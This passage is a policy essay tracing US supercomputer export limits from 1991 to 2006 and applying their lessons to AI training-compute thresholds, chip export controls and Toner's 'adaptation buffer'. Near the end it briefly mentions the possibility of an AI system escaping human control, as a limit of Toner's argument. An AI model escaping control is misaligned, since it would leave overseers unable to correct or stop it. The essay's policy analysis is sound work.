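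From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Exports to Western Europe and Japan had no limit, while exports to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, had a fairly low one. The table shows the general limit up to 1994 and the limit for civilian buyers in those countries afterwards. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

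| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | replaced the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | workstations had reached the old limit |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | computers of this speed would soon be too common to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | rapid technical progress |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | mass-produced servers and workstations |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | rapid technical progress |
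| January 2001 | 85,000 | buyers could link small computers into clusters |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | a common server with 32 new Intel chips reached this speed |

The dates are announcement dates, except those for 1994 and 1996, which are when the new rules took effect. Until August 2000, military buyers faced a lower limit, which was 2,000 in 1996.

Most of the pressure to raise the limit came from mass-market products. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000) pointed to servers and workstations that manufacturers were selling by the million. The Commerce Department cited only technical progress for the later increases, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000)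 and the bureau's notices of 2001 and 2002.

Between June 1991 and January 2002, the limit rose 974-fold, or by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The TOP500's entry level grew by a factor of 1.91 a year over the same period. The officials were responding to the same improvement in processors, not tracking the list. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

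### Finding the level too widespread to control

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining between industry and government with a method that others could repeat. They argued that export controls make sense only if three things are true: important military problems require very fast computers, some hostile countries could use such computers, and governments can control their sale. Their method tests the first and third by looking for a gap between two levels.

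1. Find the fastest computer that governments can no longer control. This depends on how many units manufacturers have sold, how small the machine is, how many dealers handle it and how easily a buyer can upgrade it. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a mass-market model becomes uncontrollable two years after its release. If a hostile country already has something faster, use that instead.
2. List the military uses of computing and find the slowest machine that can do each one adequately.
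3. Check whether any important uses need more speed than the level found in step 1. If some do, set the limit between that level and the least demanding of those uses. If none do, controls have no purpose.

In mid-1995 the uncontrollable level, below which governments could not effectively restrict access to computers, was between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. It was expected to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. One group of military uses, including the development of sonar and radar systems, began at around 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at around 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore give up very little that was still worth protecting, but it would last only until about 1997.

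They used the TOP500 in the third step. On the June 1995 list, at least 250 machines were faster than the uncontrollable level, which showed that some machines could still be controlled. They compared this with about 600 military research and testing programs, a large share of which needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, a speed that could no longer be controlled. The speed a program required also tended to fall over time as programmers found better methods, while the uncontrollable level rose.

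Of the work on export limits, the study by Goodman and colleagues comes closest to addressing the lag. They used the list to count how many machines had reached a given speed at one point in time, and they noted that the gap between its top and bottom was widening. They did not measure how long other machines took to match a former number one.

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, criticized the study's evidence. The study's estimate of the uncontrollable level relied on judgment. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The auditors also found that countries such as China could not readily make unrestricted purchases of computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The study's claim that computers were too widespread to control may therefore have meant that controlling them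 would be too expensive, and nobody had calculated the expense. The government had nevertheless used the study as a main basis for the 1996 limits.

### What the controls achieved and what defeated them

The controls worked well in the Cold War, when American and Japanese firms built nearly all the fast machines. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which hostile countries had secretly obtained one.

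After 1996 the export controls covered much less. Licenses issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and was fined $8.5 million. China allowed no inspections of exported computers until 1998.

Even perfectly enforced controls could not have prevented a country from building its first nuclear bomb, though they could have slowed the improvement of an existing arsenal. A Department of Energy study, which GAO summarized, concluded that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. Faster machines would help China most, because it already had test data and could use simulations to improve its weapons if a treaty banned further tests.

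Buyers could get around limits on individual machines by legally importing many computers below the limit and linking them into a cluster with ordinary network equipment. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters with speeds of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000. The auditors called the control system "ineffective". However, experts at Los Alamos told them that running a cluster was harder than building one, and some programs could not be split among separate computers.

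A few weeks later, the Clinton administration tripled the limit. It had found "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware" that would solve the problem, according to LinuxSecurity's *US government throws in towel on computer export limits*. The controls continued mainly because a 1998 law required them.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department abandoned MTOPS. The new measure, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains, counts only FP64 operations. Officials multiply a machine's theoretical speed by 0.9 if it uses vector processors and by 0.3 if it does not, and compare the result with a limit of 0.75 Tflop/s. An ordinary cluster could therefore reach

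0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 Tflop/s

before its seller needed a license. The entry level of the TOP500 was about 2 Tflop/s at the time, so the limit was close to the bottom of the list. The department justified it partly by pointing to clusters in China that already ranked on the TOP500. The list served as proof that a speed had spread too far to control.

### Limits on AI training

Current AI laws base their thresholds on the computation used to train a model, rather than the speed of the machine. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train one, the law treats the model as a possible source of "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission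 has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

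Neither law bans models that exceed its limit, so a limit set too low would have milder consequences than it had for computer exporters. But the cost of reaching each limit is falling. Assuming Stargate Abilene's capital cost and chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 10^25 operations cost about $6 million in chips and electricity, and 10^26 cost about $60 million. If the price of the same chip speed keeps falling by a factor of 1.3 each year, reaching California's limit will cost $6 million in about nine years. California's revenue condition would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

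The number of models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation grows quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 56 models, from 29 organizations, trained with more computation than GPT-3, only four years after GPT-3's release. Epoch AI counted over 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, little more than two years after GPT-4 became the first. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

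A limit can also be relative, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. One median forecast is that such a limit would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

To see the reason for the difference, suppose each developer's largest training run is half the size of the one ranked just above it, and every developer's runs grow fivefold a year, about the recent rate for the largest runs.

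| Year | Leader's largest run | Developers above 10^25 | Developers within a tenth of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 11 | 4 |

The fixed limit covers more developers each year, even though their order and relative sizes never change. The relative limit rises as the leader grows, so it always covers the same four developers.

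The idea of a relative limit is older than AI law. Before 1991, the United States and Japan kept a list of about ten machines that worked partly as a relative limit, although they also added new computers above a fixed speed. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described fixed limits for supercomputers as already obsolete and proposed an index that would change with the technology.

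A limit set relative to the largest training run has a serious drawback if the danger comes from a particular ability. The largest runs grow fivefold a year, so a record-setting model falls below a tenth of the largest run after about 17 months. A limit set at a tenth then no longer covers that model or later ones of the same size, even if they can do just as much harm.

A fixed limit on computation doesn't solve this, because algorithms keep improving. If the computation needed to match GPT-4 falls 2.7-fold a year, it drops below the European limit of 10^25 operations after nine months. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which outscored GPT-4, used about 4 × 10^24, less than half the limit. A fixed limit can cover many harmless models while missing some that are more capable than those it was meant to cover.

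### Using the delay to prepare

Even if governments cannot stop a dangerous AI ability from spreading, they may still have time to prepare for it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what the most advanced models will be able to do and ends when anyone can get a model that can do the same.

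In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the most advanced models and policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The first kind always involves a few developers with huge clusters. The second involves more people every year, because the cost of reproducing the ability keeps falling. She compares the second kind to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the few facilities with enough uranium, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of it.

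She recommends using the buffer to strengthen defenses. Governments could help power and water companies prepare for AI-assisted hacking, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. Some of these measures require no AI. In her view, the buffer for biological weapons had begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known threats.

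Bernardi and colleagues make a similar argument and divide the preparations by when they take effect. For example, a government could discourage terrorists from attacking a power grid by getting better at detecting and prosecuting hackers. Utilities can make their systems harder to break into by finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. If an attack still succeeds, backup generators keep hospitals running. These measures work even after the model has spread because they don't depend on who owns it.

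They also explain that a fixed limit on capability eventually becomes impractical because it would apply to ever smaller developers and perhaps one day to individual citizens. They think a relative limit may remain workable for longer, but only alongside preparations for the capabilities that fall below it.

Neither Toner nor Bernardi and colleagues use the TOP500 lag as evidence. They base their case on the falling cost of AI training.

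### Prolonging the delay with chip export controls

Keeping advanced chips away from rivals is one way to lengthen the buffer. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it adopted a measure that resembles MTOPS: a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the chip reportedly used for GPT-4, scores

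312 × 16 = 4,992,

just above the line, while the H100 scores about 15,800. The limit even caught the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, much as the 1991 limit had caught workstations. In January 2026 the government began to consider some sales of chips as fast as the H200 to China case by case.

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) models how export controls weaken even if the policy never changes. Each potential user compares the value of an ability with the cost of acquiring it. Export controls raise that cost and exclude users for whom the ability was barely worth the price. But the underlying cost keeps falling, so more users find the ability worthwhile and the government has more of them to watch.

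The formula for the lag gives a rough idea of how much time a higher price buys. If the cost of training a given model falls 3.5-fold a year and controls multiply a buyer's costs by k, the delay is

ln(k) ÷ ln(3.5).

Computing power costs about two and a half times as much at Huawei's site in Horinger as at Colossus 2, which would correspond to a delay of about nine months. Even a tenfold increase in costs would correspond to a delay of less than two years. The delay can be much longer for a company like Huawei, which cannot get enough chips for a very large cluster.

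For this reason, Toner considers chip controls useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. The factors that Goodman and colleagues used lead to a similar conclusion. AI chips are small, manufacturers sell them by the million, and dealers can resell them, so small numbers will leak. A cluster that needs a gigawatt of power is visible from space and takes many months to build. Linking uncontrolled personal computers defeated the old limits, but it would not come close to matching such a cluster.

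Foreign competition is also weaker than it was in the 1990s. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Toner agreed with her interviewer that China cannot make the chips needed to supply the customers the United States turns away, though chip companies claim it will supply them. This favors controls for now, but that would change if Huawei solved its production problems.

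Sytsma concludes that controls give governments a limited period, which they should use to build defenses. He suggests concentrating on the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the model is widely available. For a biological weapon, these could include the synthetic DNA that Toner wants suppliers to screen.

### Objections to relying on exclusivity

Nobody knows in advance how long a period of exclusivity will last. The best downloadable models have recently been about four to ten months behind the best closed ones, while training thousands of utility workers or building vaccine factories takes years. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its harms. Toner admits that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to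 prepare. She argues only that preparing is a better bet than trying to prevent the spread forever.

Toner doesn't expect the buffer to be enough if AI progresses so fast that society faces new weapons, mass unemployment and an international crisis all within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that society could adapt to an AI system that escapes human control.

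The other main objection is that exclusivity concentrates power. While an ability is exclusive, its owners can use it for their own purposes, and outsiders depend on them to share it for defense. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. Bernardi and colleagues argue that openly published models help distribute decision-making power more widely and make markets less concentrated. Restricting those models would lose some of these benefits. Enforcement can also concentrate power in governments. Toner warns that a serious attempt to keep everyone from getting a fixed ability would become more invasive every year, because it would have to monitor more people.

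Selling chips more widely doesn't necessarily solve this problem, since the buyer may be a government that already has too much power. In the same interview, Toner discussed a reported plan to supply the United Arab Emirates with hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. The sale would give another country a large share of computing power, but that country bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents.
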